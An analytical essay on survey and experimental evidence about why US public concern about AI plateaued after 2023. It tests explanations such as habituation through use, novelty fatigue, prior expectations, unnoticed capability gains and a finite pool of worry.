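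People may have got used to AI by using it, but comparing users with non-users can't establish this, because people who were already relaxed about AI were probably quicker to take it up (a selection effect). In a survey of 180 nursing students, *Dual mediating effects of anxiety to use and acceptance attitude* found a correlation of −0.28 between anxiety about AI and the intention to use it, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The link is fairly weak and covers only intentions, but it is in the direction we would expect from a selection effect.

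Larger surveys have the same problem if they ask people only once. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and listed experience with ChatGPT among the main factors associated with concern about AI. They had predicted that people with more experience would be less concerned, because they thought experience shapes attitudes. But a single survey would find the same association if attitudes had shaped experience instead.

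*Between AI fear and digital agency*, an online survey experiment with 1,800 participants, names "digital habituation" as one of the ways in which exposure to technology lowers perceived risk. Participants who were comfortable with technology did see less risk in generative AI, but they already had that comfort when the experiment began. The researchers varied whether participants first saw political content about or made with generative AI, and this exposure made them more sensitive to the risks, especially if they knew little about AI.

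Differences by education give another reason to doubt that using AI made people more optimistic about it. By November 2025, 78% of graduates used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of people with a high school education or less. Yet 54% of graduates and 52% of the less educated group expected AI to make society worse. Graduates may have had a separate reason for pessimism that hid any effect of use, since many do the kind of office work that chatbots are good at.

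### How much could the spread of use explain?

Suppose that selection plays no part, and that a person who moves from one row of NORC's table to another takes on the outlook of the new row. Keeping each group's August answers fixed, the share of adults expecting AI to make society worse would have been

0.14 × 34% + 0.12 × 40% + 0.23 × 57% + 0.51 × 61% ≈ 54%

with April's pattern of use, and

(0.21 × 34% + 0.16 × 40% + 0.26 × 57% + 0.38 × 61%) / 1.01 ≈ 51%

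with November's. Dividing by 1.01 corrects for rounding, because November's shares add up to 101%. So a big increase in use over seven months, on assumptions very favourable to habituation, would have lowered pessimism by about three points.

The same reasoning applies to Pew's longer period. In NORC's August survey, about 45% of users of any kind expected a worse society, 16 points fewer than non-users. If another 16% of adults became users between 2024 and 2026 and each made that full change in outlook, pessimism would have fallen by

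0.16 × 16 ≈ 2.6 points.

Concern on Pew's question rose by 14 points in under eight months in 2023. If it had kept rising at anything like that rate, new users could not have offset the increase. They could have offset a rise of a point or two a year, but that would still leave most of the levelling off unexplained.

This estimate could be too low if use affects Pew's measure of concern more than expectations for society. It also leaves out people who got used to AI by watching colleagues use it or reading about it. They would count as non-users in every survey, so this version of the explanation is very hard to test.

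### What happens when researchers assign people to use AI?

Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researchers decide who uses AI. *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reports one in which 453 college-educated professionals were paid to do writing tasks from their own line of work. A random half got access to ChatGPT. On average, they finished 40% faster and their work was 18% better. Two weeks later, they were twice as likely as the others to be using ChatGPT in their real jobs.

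Their concern and excitement about AI both rose, but only temporarily. Simple habituation predicts that concern would fall, although a rise makes sense if people had just watched a program do their work. The later fading is closer to habituation, but an effect that wears off only takes people back to where they started. It can explain why first contact with ChatGPT didn't cause lasting alarm, but not why concern would fall below its earlier level.

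Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) ran a longer test in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. In the summer of 2024, they had 89 people talk to one of four chatbots about things like stress, health and relationships for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks. Another 60 people used AI as they normally would. The researchers balanced the two groups on gender, mental health and previous use of AI, and surveyed everyone weekly.

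The daily users became much more comfortable with their chatbots. Relative to starting scores, their attachment to the chatbot rose 33 percentage points more than the comparison group's, and their sense that it was empathetic rose 26 points more. Their attitudes to AI in general hardly changed. On a scale of negative attitudes, the difference between the groups was 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 points in one direction to 5 in the other. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

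This is fairly direct evidence that people can grow fond of a chatbot without changing their minds about AI. But recruitment favoured people who had already used at least one of the four chatbots, so the study provides little evidence about people who have always avoided them. Five weeks may also be too short for general attitudes to shift.

### Following the same people for longer

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, surveyed 114 of the same participants again in August 2025, a year after the experiment. Those who had been assigned daily use and those who had not gave similar answers on both positive and negative attitudes. The survey showed no sign that the five weeks of extra use had a lasting effect, though with groups of 69 and 45 it could have missed a moderate difference.

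On five-point scales, the whole sample's average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.90 to 3.65 over the year, and its average score for negative attitudes fell from 3.54 to 3.17. People also reported becoming slightly more dependent on AI. Suh and colleagues concluded that both positive and negative feelings about AI had faded. This looks like what habituation would produce, and the drop in the negative score is larger than chance would explain.

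However, it may mean the reverse. The designers of this attitude questionnaire score its negative items backwards, so a higher number means a more forgiving view of AI. Chandra and colleagues seem to have followed this rule. Among their daily users, the positive score rose by 2.1%, the negative score by 2.5% and the combined score by 2.3%, which makes sense if high numbers are favourable on both scales. If the follow-up used the same scoring, its participants became less enthusiastic about AI and more critical of it as their dependence on it grew over the year.

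Even if the scoring were settled, the change over the year would be weak evidence about the effect of using AI, because there was no comparison group of people who didn't use it. News about AI, politics or the job market could have changed everyone's attitudes at once.

Concern can also seem to fall in a long study because the more critical participants drop out. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026), a study of AI in museums, used repeated interviews with the same people between 2023 and 2026, and its sample shrank from 23 to 19. Both collection researchers left, including one who had been among the strongest critics of AI. Resistance to AI appeared to soften in later interviews, but the paper acknowledges that losing those two may have contributed. Annual interviews may also have led participants to pay more attention to AI than they otherwise would have, or to tell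 a neat story about how they had changed.

A national panel that recorded each person's use of AI and worry about it every year would be much better evidence. Researchers could check whether people worry less after they start using AI or were already less worried beforehand. They can't tell which from the large polls, because these mostly publish results for different people each time or for whole groups.

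### Familiarity and negative views can rise together

Gallup found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good also rose over those two years. Both increases occurred in every age group, so they didn't come from younger people learning about AI while older people grew suspicious of it. Self-reported knowledge isn't the same as use, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people worry less about AI as they become familiar with it.

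NORC's surveys show a similar pattern among women. The share of women who used AI in their personal lives rose from 43% in April 2025 to 56% in August and 58% in November, a bigger increase than among men. But the share of women expecting AI to make society worse also rose, from 51% in August to 59% in November, which is the opposite of what should happen if using AI reassured people. Among men, it went from 52% to 49%. Each survey included about 550 women, so after allowing for weighting, the eight-point rise is only slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and the evidence is suggestive at best.

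In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people under 35 were both the most nervous and the most excited about AI. Young people are also among the heaviest users. In the United States, 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, twice the share among older adults, and Americans under 30 are the group whose concern has kept rising. Young users may still be calmer than young non-users. But the Ipsos result resembles that of the writing experiment, in which using ChatGPT increased both concern and excitement. Both results suggest that contact with AI can strengthen people's feelings about it, whether positive or negative.

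### Today's chatbots and tomorrow's AI

Much of the evidence that people got used to AI concerns the tools they already have. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people used a chatbot over several sessions. They found it more competent and useful each time and felt closer to it. Their view of the chatbot could improve without changing how they felt about more powerful systems that nobody has built yet.

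In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, adults were more positive about chatbots' effect on their own productivity than about AI's future effect on society. Although only about half of adults use chatbots, 30% said chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said they hurt it. When asked about the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to have a positive impact on society and 40% expected a negative one. So at least 14% of adults (30% minus 16%) found chatbots helpful for their productivity but didn't expect AI to have a positive impact on society.

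That position is consistent. A translator may be delighted with how quickly a chatbot drafts her letters and, for the same reason, expect to lose all her clients within five years. Another user may decide that a program that still gets simple facts wrong is unlikely to take over the world. Regular use gives people a better idea of what AI can do, but whether that reassures them depends on what they had assumed and feared.

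Gallup's polling suggests that some Americans have come to see AI as more capable. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of that shift was towards seeing AI as about as good as a person, and the share who thought it was better hardly rose. Over the last year of that period, more Americans also came to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

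Fear that AI will end the human race had almost returned to its 2023 level by the spring of 2026, when about half of Americans used chatbots. Of all the questions in these polls, the one about this fear deals most with future systems.

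## Did new releases stop surprising people?

New releases seem to have kept surprising people after general concern levelled off. In May 2024, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, according to Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) in *What does the public think about AI? US, 2024*, a report for the research company Public First. That was about a fifth higher than the year before, so the 2023 figure was a little over 40%. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll also found 51%.

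Three explanations for the plateau depend on how people respond to new releases. Novelty fatigue would mean that people noticed each advance but reacted less and less, because impressive demonstrations began to feel alike. Unlike habituation, it doesn't require personal use, since someone can tire of AI announcements without using a chatbot. Prior expectation would mean that people had assumed in 2023 that AI would keep improving, so their concern that year already reflected the advances they expected. Non-recognition would mean that people didn't see how much more capable AI had become, so they had nothing to react to.

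All three explanations would produce the same flat line on Pew's question, but they predict different answers to other questions. If people were tired of releases, their reactions should have shrunk from one release to the next, and their excitement should have faded along with their worry. If they had expected the progress, most of them should say AI is moving about as fast as they thought it would. If they hadn't noticed the progress, their ratings of what AI can do should have hardly changed.

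### How worrying in advance works

Suppose a film editor puts the risk of serious harm from AI at 30% if AI soon makes convincing video, and at 20% if it doesn't. Until she finds out, her overall estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks such video is. If she thinks it 60% likely, the estimate is

(0.6 × 30%) + (0.4 × 20%) = 26%.

When the video arrives, her estimate goes up to 30%, a rise of four points. A dentist who agrees with her about the dangers, but thought such video only 10% likely, starts from

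(0.1 × 30%) + (0.9 × 20%) = 21%

and goes up by nine points to the same 30%. The editor reacts less because most of her worry about video was already in her estimate.

Even so, an advance that people expect should still raise their worry a little, unless they were certain it would come. A poll might miss this partly because it offers only a few answers. If the editor and the dentist both call themselves concerned once they put the risk above 25%, the editor, who was already above 25%, gives the same answer as before, and only the dentist changes his.

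Disappointments matter too. If convincing video had failed to appear, the editor's estimate would have fallen from 26% to 20%. She therefore thought there was a 60% chance of a four-point rise and a 40% chance of a six-point fall, and

(0.6 × 4) − (0.4 × 6) = 0.

She had no reason to expect her estimate to rise rather than fall. If the public's expectations were about right, some developments would have raised people's estimates and others would have lowered them, and average concern could have stayed flat for years however quickly AI improved. But then we'd expect roughly as many people to have found AI progress slower than expected as found it faster.

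The example also assumes that convincing video makes AI more dangerous. Someone who puts the risk at 25% whether or not AI can produce such video has no reason to worry more when it does, even if the result astonishes them.

### What did people expect in 2023?

Americans expected a great deal from AI, at least in their survey answers. The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey asked them how many years it would take for various kinds of AI to exist. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median guess for sentient AI in spring 2023 was five years. A fifth of respondents thought it already existed, and a tenth thought it never would.

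Sentience, which the survey defined as the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering, is an imperfect proxy for capability, because a program could become much more capable without feeling anything. A further AIMS survey, finished that July, asked about capability more directly. The median guess was five years until human-level AI, five until superintelligence and only two until artificial general intelligence (AGI).

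Someone who really believed all this would have had little reason to be alarmed by later releases. She would have expected AGI by mid-2025, so GPT-5, released that August, might even have disappointed her.

Few people probably believed it in that sense. AGI usually means AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person can, so it should arrive at about the same time as human-level AI, not three years before it. In AIMS, 24% of people said no when asked simply whether AI could ever be sentient, more than twice the share who answered "never" when asked to guess how many years it would take. The gap is even odder because only the simpler question had a "not sure" option, so undecided people didn't have to say no. People probably made up a lot of these numbers on the spot.

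The format of the question also makes a big difference. Public First asked people to choose a period instead of typing a number. In 2023, 56% of Americans it polled thought AI would be as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, and its British respondents on average expected human-level AI in the 2030s. The AIMS median for human-level AI works out at 2028.

It isn't even clear that expectations rose between 2021 and 2023. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that the median expected wait for sentient AI had fallen from ten years to five, but that the change was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues later analysed the same two surveys and called the change significant, but advised caution because the instructions had changed. In 2021, respondents had to type 0 for "never" and −1 for "already", and the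 2023 survey swapped these codes. Anyone who thought in 2021 that sentient AI already existed, and typed 0 to mean "zero years from now", was recorded as thinking it would never exist. The median excludes everyone who answered "never", so such mistakes would have made the 2021 wait look longer than it was.

A bigger problem with using prior expectation to explain the levelling off is that people expected rapid progress well before 2023. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a survey from before ChatGPT in which the median American respondent gave a 54% chance that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant work better than a typical person by 2028. In two surveys from the 2010s, experts put the date for even odds between 2040 and 2061. In an older British poll by YouGov, 21% thought robots had already overtaken people in intelligence and 38% thought they would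 in time. If expecting powerful AI makes people less alarmed when it appears, it should have softened the reaction to ChatGPT as well, but concern on Pew's question rose by 14 points.

But people may have learned something different in 2023, because prominent researchers and executives warned that spring that AI could be catastrophic. In the example, such warnings would raise the 30% and the 20% themselves, so worry would jump whatever people had expected of the technology. People would then have learned from later releases only that AI was becoming powerful, which they already believed. This explanation is consistent with the polls, but testing it would require asking people both how likely AI was to reach a given ability and how dangerous it would be if it did.

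YouGov has the best repeated measure of expectations. In April 2023, 57% of Americans thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, according to YouGov's *How likely do you think it is that artificial intelligence (AI) will* (2023). The share who thought this likely, or thought it had already happened, was 60% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026. The 2023 figure excludes people who thought AI was already more intelligent, so if anything the belief has become slightly less common.

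This result partly fits the idea that people already expected the progress, because a majority held the belief before most of the releases. But if progress had confirmed what people expected, some of the doubters should have changed their minds, and apparently they didn't. The word "eventually" may be part of the problem, since someone who thinks machines will overtake us in 200 years can answer "likely" every time without having expected anything like Veo 3 in 2025.

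More specific forecasts suggest the reverse of the pattern in the GovAI survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a panel that regularly makes predictions about AI, found that experts predicted much faster progress than members of the public did. An advance the experts expected could therefore still surprise most people, although many of the public participants had been unusually engaged in earlier research and may not be typical.

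### More people were surprised, and very few were disappointed

Quinnipiac's question is the most direct test of whether people had already expected AI's pace of development. Besides the 51% who thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said it was about as fast and only 8% said it was slower. So more than a third of Americans may have expected this pace, but most did not.

The rise in surprise between 2023 and 2024 is even harder to dismiss, because it came just as concern levelled off. Dupont and colleagues found a similar rise in Britain, where 54% thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, up by more than a third from the year before, which implies a 2023 figure of about 40%. Chance is unlikely to explain similar rises in two separate national samples. In 2025, Public First reported that AI was "continuing to develop faster than Americans expect".

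One weakness of the question, though, is that respondents can compare progress with expectations they held at any time. Someone who had never thought about AI before ChatGPT could answer "faster than I expected" in every survey since, even if nothing after 2022 had surprised them. The 51% in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that the releases of 2025 surprised anybody. The increase from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence, because some people who hadn't been surprised in 2023 must have been surprised a year later.

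People's forecasts for human-level AI barely changed, though anyone who thought AI was developing faster than expected should presumably have moved their forecast earlier. In 2024, 55% of Americans expected human-level AI by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% in 2023. The British figure went from 49% to 47%. Perhaps by "faster than expected" people meant that AI was arriving in their lives faster, through news stories and new buttons in their software, rather than that the technology itself was improving faster.

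Surprise seems to go with concern. In the Quinnipiac poll, 56% of women and 45% of men thought AI was moving faster than expected, and 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about it. This fits the example, where the person who didn't see the advance coming reacts more. The same pattern would also appear if people who dislike AI are quicker to complain about its speed.

If more people were surprised, and surprise raises concern, the flat result on Pew's question is still unexplained. Many of the surprises may have been pleasant, or at least not frightening. A fluent chatbot could exceed someone's expectations without making AI seem more dangerous to them.

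### Do people know what AI can do?

Non-recognition has better support. The main evidence is Gallup's comparison of 2023 and 2026, because it covers almost the whole period. For driving a car, financial advice and medical advice, the share of Americans who thought AI did worse than people fell by only five to seven percentage points. For hiring recommendations, it hardly changed. Helping students with homework was the only task for which the share who thought AI was better than a person rose, from 26% to 29%. METR estimates that the length of task the leading models could complete grew more than twentyfold over roughly the same years.

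This comparison is a bit unfair to the public. METR tests mostly software work, which few people see, and driving uses a different kind of AI from chatbots. People may also think AI's medical advice is worse for reasons other than accuracy, such as having nobody to hold responsible if it is wrong. But if most people had noticed a dramatic improvement, we'd expect at least one of these figures to have moved by more than seven points.

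A single reading from July 2026 also looks low. In YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, 33% said AI was better at thinking than the average person, 29% said it was worse and 25% said they were about the same. Against the average college professor, the split was 30% to 29%. AI did best on questions that require factual knowledge, where 44% thought it better than people and 18% thought it worse, and did badly on creativity, with 25% against 37%. (Anyone who believes that machines don't think at all would reasonably have answered "worse" for the professor, and for the toddler who was also on the list.)

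Sometimes people miss progress because they had already overestimated AI. In 2024, Dupont and colleagues found that Americans thought AI models were best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic, which was close to the opposite of the truth at the time. Chatbots that spring could write a touching condolence letter but get a long multiplication wrong. Reasoning models, which began to arrive that September, were far better at maths, but this was not news to people who already thought of AI as a giant calculator.

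Fake video is a more worrying case. In May 2024, 46% of Americans were not confident they could detect fake AI-generated content online. In March 2026, after the release of Veo 3 and Sora 2, 42% told Quinnipiac they were not confident they could tell a real video or recording from an AI fake. The questions differ, so the four-point fall in the share who lacked confidence may mean nothing. But if people knew how good the fakes had become, their confidence should have dropped sharply, and there is no sign that it did. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 28% said they had shared a video they later found out was AI-generated, and the true share must be higher because some people never find out.

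Yet people clearly noticed that AI was moving quickly. In mid-2023, 49% of the AIMS respondents said the pace of AI development was too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63% in February 2026. Both surveys allowed people to say they were not sure, and leaving those people out gives

49 / 81 ≈ 60% in 2023 and 63 / 84 = 75% in 2026.

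The AIMS survey used volunteer panels and Pew used a randomly selected one, so part of the 15-point difference could come from the samples. However, YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), which also used volunteers, found 71% that May and recorded nobody as unsure.

These results are compatible if people mostly learn about the pace of AI secondhand. A person can hear every week that AI is advancing quickly, and agree that it's going too fast, without knowing what the latest model can do that last year's couldn't. So people may recognise that AI is progressing in general but not notice particular new abilities.

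Even then, recognising AI's abilities might not make people more worried. In YouGov's July survey, people who used AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never used it to say that it beat humans at factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity. Regular users are also more optimistic about AI, as the polls on use show. People choose whether to use AI, so the groups may differ in other ways, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that the public would be alarmed if it knew what AI could do.

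Differences between age groups also cast doubt on a simple link between pace and concern. Concern has risen the most since 2023 among adults under 30, yet they were the least likely age group in YouGov's May poll to say that AI was moving too fast, at 64%, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over.

### How did people react to particular releases?

Nobody appears to have published surveys of public concern about AI that used the same questions and comparable random samples in the week before and the week after the release of Sora, GPT-4o's voice, DeepSeek R1 or Veo 3. There also doesn't seem to be an experiment comparing concern about AI between people shown clips from Sora or Veo 3 and people shown nothing.

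Such an experiment would be inexpensive and could help distinguish between the explanations. Before showing the clips, researchers could ask people what they thought AI could already do and what they expected it to do within a year. If non-recognition is right, the clips should most alarm people who had underrated what AI could do. If prior expectation is right, people who had expected such video should react least. If fatigue is right, even people surprised by the clips should react weakly, especially those who follow AI news closely.

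For now, the nearest substitute is to compare polls that happen to have been taken before and after a release. The table does this for two questions that YouGov has repeated since 2024 or earlier. o1-preview was also released between the polls in the GPT-4o row.

| Release | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction | Expect negative effects on society |
|---|---|---|
| Sora preview, February 15, 2024 | 43% (Nov 2023) to 39% (Mar 2024) | – |
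| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | 39% (Mar 2024) to 36% (Dec 2024) | 42% (Mar 2024) to 34% (Dec 2024) |
| DeepSeek R1, January 20, 2025 | 36% (Dec 2024) to 37% (Mar 2025) | 34% (Dec 2024) to 40% (Mar 2025) |
| Veo 3, May 20, 2025 | 37% (Mar 2025) to 43% (Jun 2025) | 41% (Apr 2025) to 47% (Jun 2025) |
| Sora 2, September 30, 2025 | 43% (Jun 2025) to 45% (Mar–Apr 2026) | 45% (Aug 2025) to 49% (Jan 2026) |

Both measures fell across the 2024 releases, and the largest rises came around DeepSeek R1 and Veo 3 in 2025. If novelty fatigue were the main reason for the plateau, the largest rises should have followed the earliest releases. Sora's preview was the first time most people could have seen AI video of that quality, but a month later fear of extinction was, if anything, lower than in November.

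If people were growing tired of new AI releases, their reactions should have shrunk over time, and these polls don't show that pattern. They also don't show that Veo 3 frightened anyone, because they were taken weeks or months apart, much else happened in the first half of 2025, and the six-point rises are barely larger than chance would usually produce.

If people had tired of new releases, their excitement about AI should also have fallen. Ipsos found no such fall in the United States between 2023 and 2025. Britain fits that explanation better, because excitement there dropped sharply. But British nervousness stayed roughly level, so if people there did grow bored with AI, they became less excited without becoming much less worried.

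## Was public attention already full?

The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI kept growing for at least two years after 2023, so public attention wasn't already full. Prices, politics and war kept AI near the bottom of people's priorities, but that can't explain why answers hardly changed when pollsters asked about AI directly.

Attention saturation means that more AI news has little effect because AI or other issues have already used up people's attention. The term covers three separate possible explanations. Nearly everyone may have heard of AI by 2023, so later news reached few new people. Other worries may have drawn attention away from AI. Or AI may have been in the news so constantly that single events stopped standing out.

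### Had everyone already heard of AI?

By 2025, 95% of American adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, so very few were left who hadn't heard of it. The table shows the awareness figures from Gottfried and colleagues alongside Pew's measure of concern. The 2026 awareness figures are from February, and the 2026 concern figure is from June.

| Year | Heard "a lot" about AI | Heard at least "a little" | More concerned than excited |
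|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% | 85% | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 90% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 94% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 95% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 96% | 52% |

Most of the 2023 jump in concern came from people who had already heard of AI. Concern rose by 14 points that year, while the share who had heard of AI rose by five. Even if all the newcomers became concerned, they would account for only five of the 14 points. More news had made the others more concerned once, so it could have done so again.

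The share who had heard "a lot" about AI grew by seven points a year for three years. Concern jumped in the first year but stayed flat in the next two, even as more people heard a lot about AI. Awareness then almost stopped growing, although Pew also dropped a short introduction from the question in 2026, so the last figure is harder to compare with earlier ones. In that final year, the share of Americans telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose by eight points. If a lack of new listeners had been holding concern down, its effect should have been strongest that year.

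Awareness of chatbots in particular still had room to grow. In August 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT came out, only 72% of adults had heard at least a little about AI chatbots, including 28% who had heard a lot. By February 2026, those shares had risen to 87% and 44%.

Awareness also grew in the University of South Carolina's tracking survey, where the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" or "a great deal" about AI rose from 36% in November 2024 to 44% in July 2025 (USC, 2025). Over the same period, the share who were more concerned than excited fell from 33% to 26%, but the share who thought AI had a mostly negative effect on society rose from 22% to 28%. Hearing more about AI evidently doesn't move every answer in the same direction. Pew found that nearly twice as large a share were more concerned than excited that summer, so the USC respondents also seem unusually relaxed about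 AI.

One of the tracker's results does suggest that some people had stopped paying attention to AI. The share who said they had heard nothing at all about it more than doubled, to 7%. People are unlikely to have forgotten that AI exists, so the increase may mean that some had lost interest, or only that the second sample included more people who don't follow the news.

### Is there a limit to how much people can worry about?

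The claim that other worries crowded out AI rests on an idea from psychology called the finite pool of worry. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. As Sisco and colleagues define it, people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. If that is right, someone who began to worry about her mortgage in 2024 might have worried less about AI, even if nothing had reassured her about it.

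Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, applied the idea to climate change in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk* (2006). She advised anyone trying to raise concern about global warming to do it carefully, because people might become less concerned about other important risks. She thought worry was important because people who aren't alarmed by a hazard don't take precautions against it.

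Early evidence for the hypothesis came from the 2008 recession, when worry about climate change seemed to give way to worry about money. The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a better test, because it gave nearly everyone a serious new worry within a few weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and the same people again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. On three of four measures, they rated climate change as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

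People talked about climate change much less but thought it was about as serious as before. Among British tweets that carried a location, the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that sharing of links about climate change on Facebook in the United States fell by 80% during the spring of 2020.

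In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) similarly found that as people's attention to COVID-19 rose, their attention to climate change fell, but their worry about climate change didn't. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of attention, and found only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* treats the two as competing theories and says that survey research appears to support the finite pool of attention.

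There are exceptions. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people did see air pollution as less of a risk during the pandemic. Their exposure to pollution had fallen and their trust in the government's ability to control it had grown, but neither change explained the drop. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence on the finite pool of worry as mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

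The climate results may also not carry over to AI. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry after years of familiarity. Most people's worry about AI is much newer and might be easier to displace. Evensen and colleagues' survey also mostly asked how serious and how real people thought climate change was, not how often they worried about it.

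### What people name as the country's biggest problem

Americans rarely mention AI when they name problems themselves. Every month, Gallup (2026) telephones a random sample and asks what they think is the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list. The table shows some of the answers from 2026. The category closest to AI is the advancement of computers and technology.

| Problem named | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
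|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government or poor leadership | 32% | 29% | 28% | 28% | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Cost of living or inflation | 11% | 8% | 10% | 11% | 15% | 14% | 11% |
| Elections or democracy | 3% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| War in the Middle East | 1% | <0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Unemployment or jobs | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
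| Computers and technology | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% | 1% | <0.5% | <0.5% | <0.5% |

In the July sample of 1,200 adults, a share below 0.5% means that fewer than about six people named computers or technology.

Answers to the question can reflect a new problem quickly. Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* dates the first American and Israeli strikes on Iran to February 28. Gallup's next survey began two days later, and mentions of war in the Middle East rose from almost nothing to 5%, then to 8% in April. But AI was already at the bottom of this list in January, so the war can't have pushed it there.

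AI already ranked low among public concerns in 2025, in Europe as well as the United States. That June, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, among other problems.

Polls of voters found much the same in 2026. When voters described their most important issue in their own words, 28% named the economy, 24% named Iran, foreign policy or war, and 15% named politics (Napolitan News Service, 2026). *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in October. On election day, PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten voters considered the economy the top issue, and about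 three in ten the state of democracy.

Political professionals seem to have judged the public's priorities the same way. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 93% of senior congressional staff expected inflation and the cost of living to be among voters' top three issues in the midterm elections, while 6% expected the same of AI or data centres.

Naming one problem in answer to these questions leaves less room for others, however much people worry about each, so none of this shows that worry is finite. Gallup's respondents gave about 1.3 answers each in July. A man who worries a great deal about his rent, his son in the navy and AI will probably leave one of them out, and next month he may leave out a different one without worrying less about any of them.

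### Did concern about AI rise when other worries eased?

A better test is to track concern about AI and another worry over time. If worry about the economy crowded out worry about AI, concern about AI should have risen when people felt better about the economy and fallen when they felt worse. Gallup asks every month whether economic conditions are getting better or worse. The table shows those answers next to the answers to its yearly question about AI.

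| Year | Economy getting worse (May) | AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 76% | 40% |
| 2024 | 70% | 31% |
| 2025 | 58% | 31% |
| 2026 | 76% | 39% |

If worry about the economy had crowded out concern about AI, the two columns should have moved in opposite directions, but they mostly moved together. Americans were most negative about AI in the two years when they were most pessimistic about the economy. Four readings are too few to show why. People who think the economy is getting worse may be more ready to believe that AI will take their jobs, or a sour national mood may lower opinions of everything.

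Pew's data don't support the crowding-out explanation any better. The share of people who thought the economy was getting worse fell from 67% in August 2023 to 59% in June 2025, which should have left more room for worry about AI, but concern hardly changed. It was also about the same a year later, when a war was under way and 72% said the economy was getting worse.

The 14-point rise in concern about AI in 2023 is also hard to explain if people were already too worried about other things to worry more about AI. About 70% of Americans thought the economy was getting worse when ChatGPT came out, and 76% did the following May.

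If other issues were crowding AI out of people's minds, the effect should be easiest to see in Rethink Priorities' question about everyday worry, because it measures how much time people spend thinking about AI. But that worry rose between 2023 and 2024 and rose slightly again in early 2025.

### Did single events stop standing out?

Constant coverage could make each event less noticeable even if people still had attention to spare. Suppose a newspaper reader saw two AI stories a week in 2022, and a big launch added ten. AI news would have reached

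(2 + 10) / 2 = 6 times

its usual level. If she was seeing 40 stories a week by 2025, another launch that added ten would have raised it to only

(40 + 10) / 40 = 1.25 times

its usual level. The second launch might be just as important, but she would be much less likely to notice a change.

Prolonged coverage can also wear people out. *A topic among others*, an interview study with Finnish journalists about pandemic reporting, describes how "issue fatigue" sets in after heavy attention. Reporters run out of angles and sources, editors become harder to persuade, and readers start to lose interest.

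To test this directly for AI, researchers could count AI stories each week and see whether the peaks around releases became smaller relative to the weeks before them. They would then need frequent polls to check whether smaller peaks went with smaller changes in concern. The yearly surveys that recorded the plateau are too infrequent for this, and the available search data are a rough substitute.

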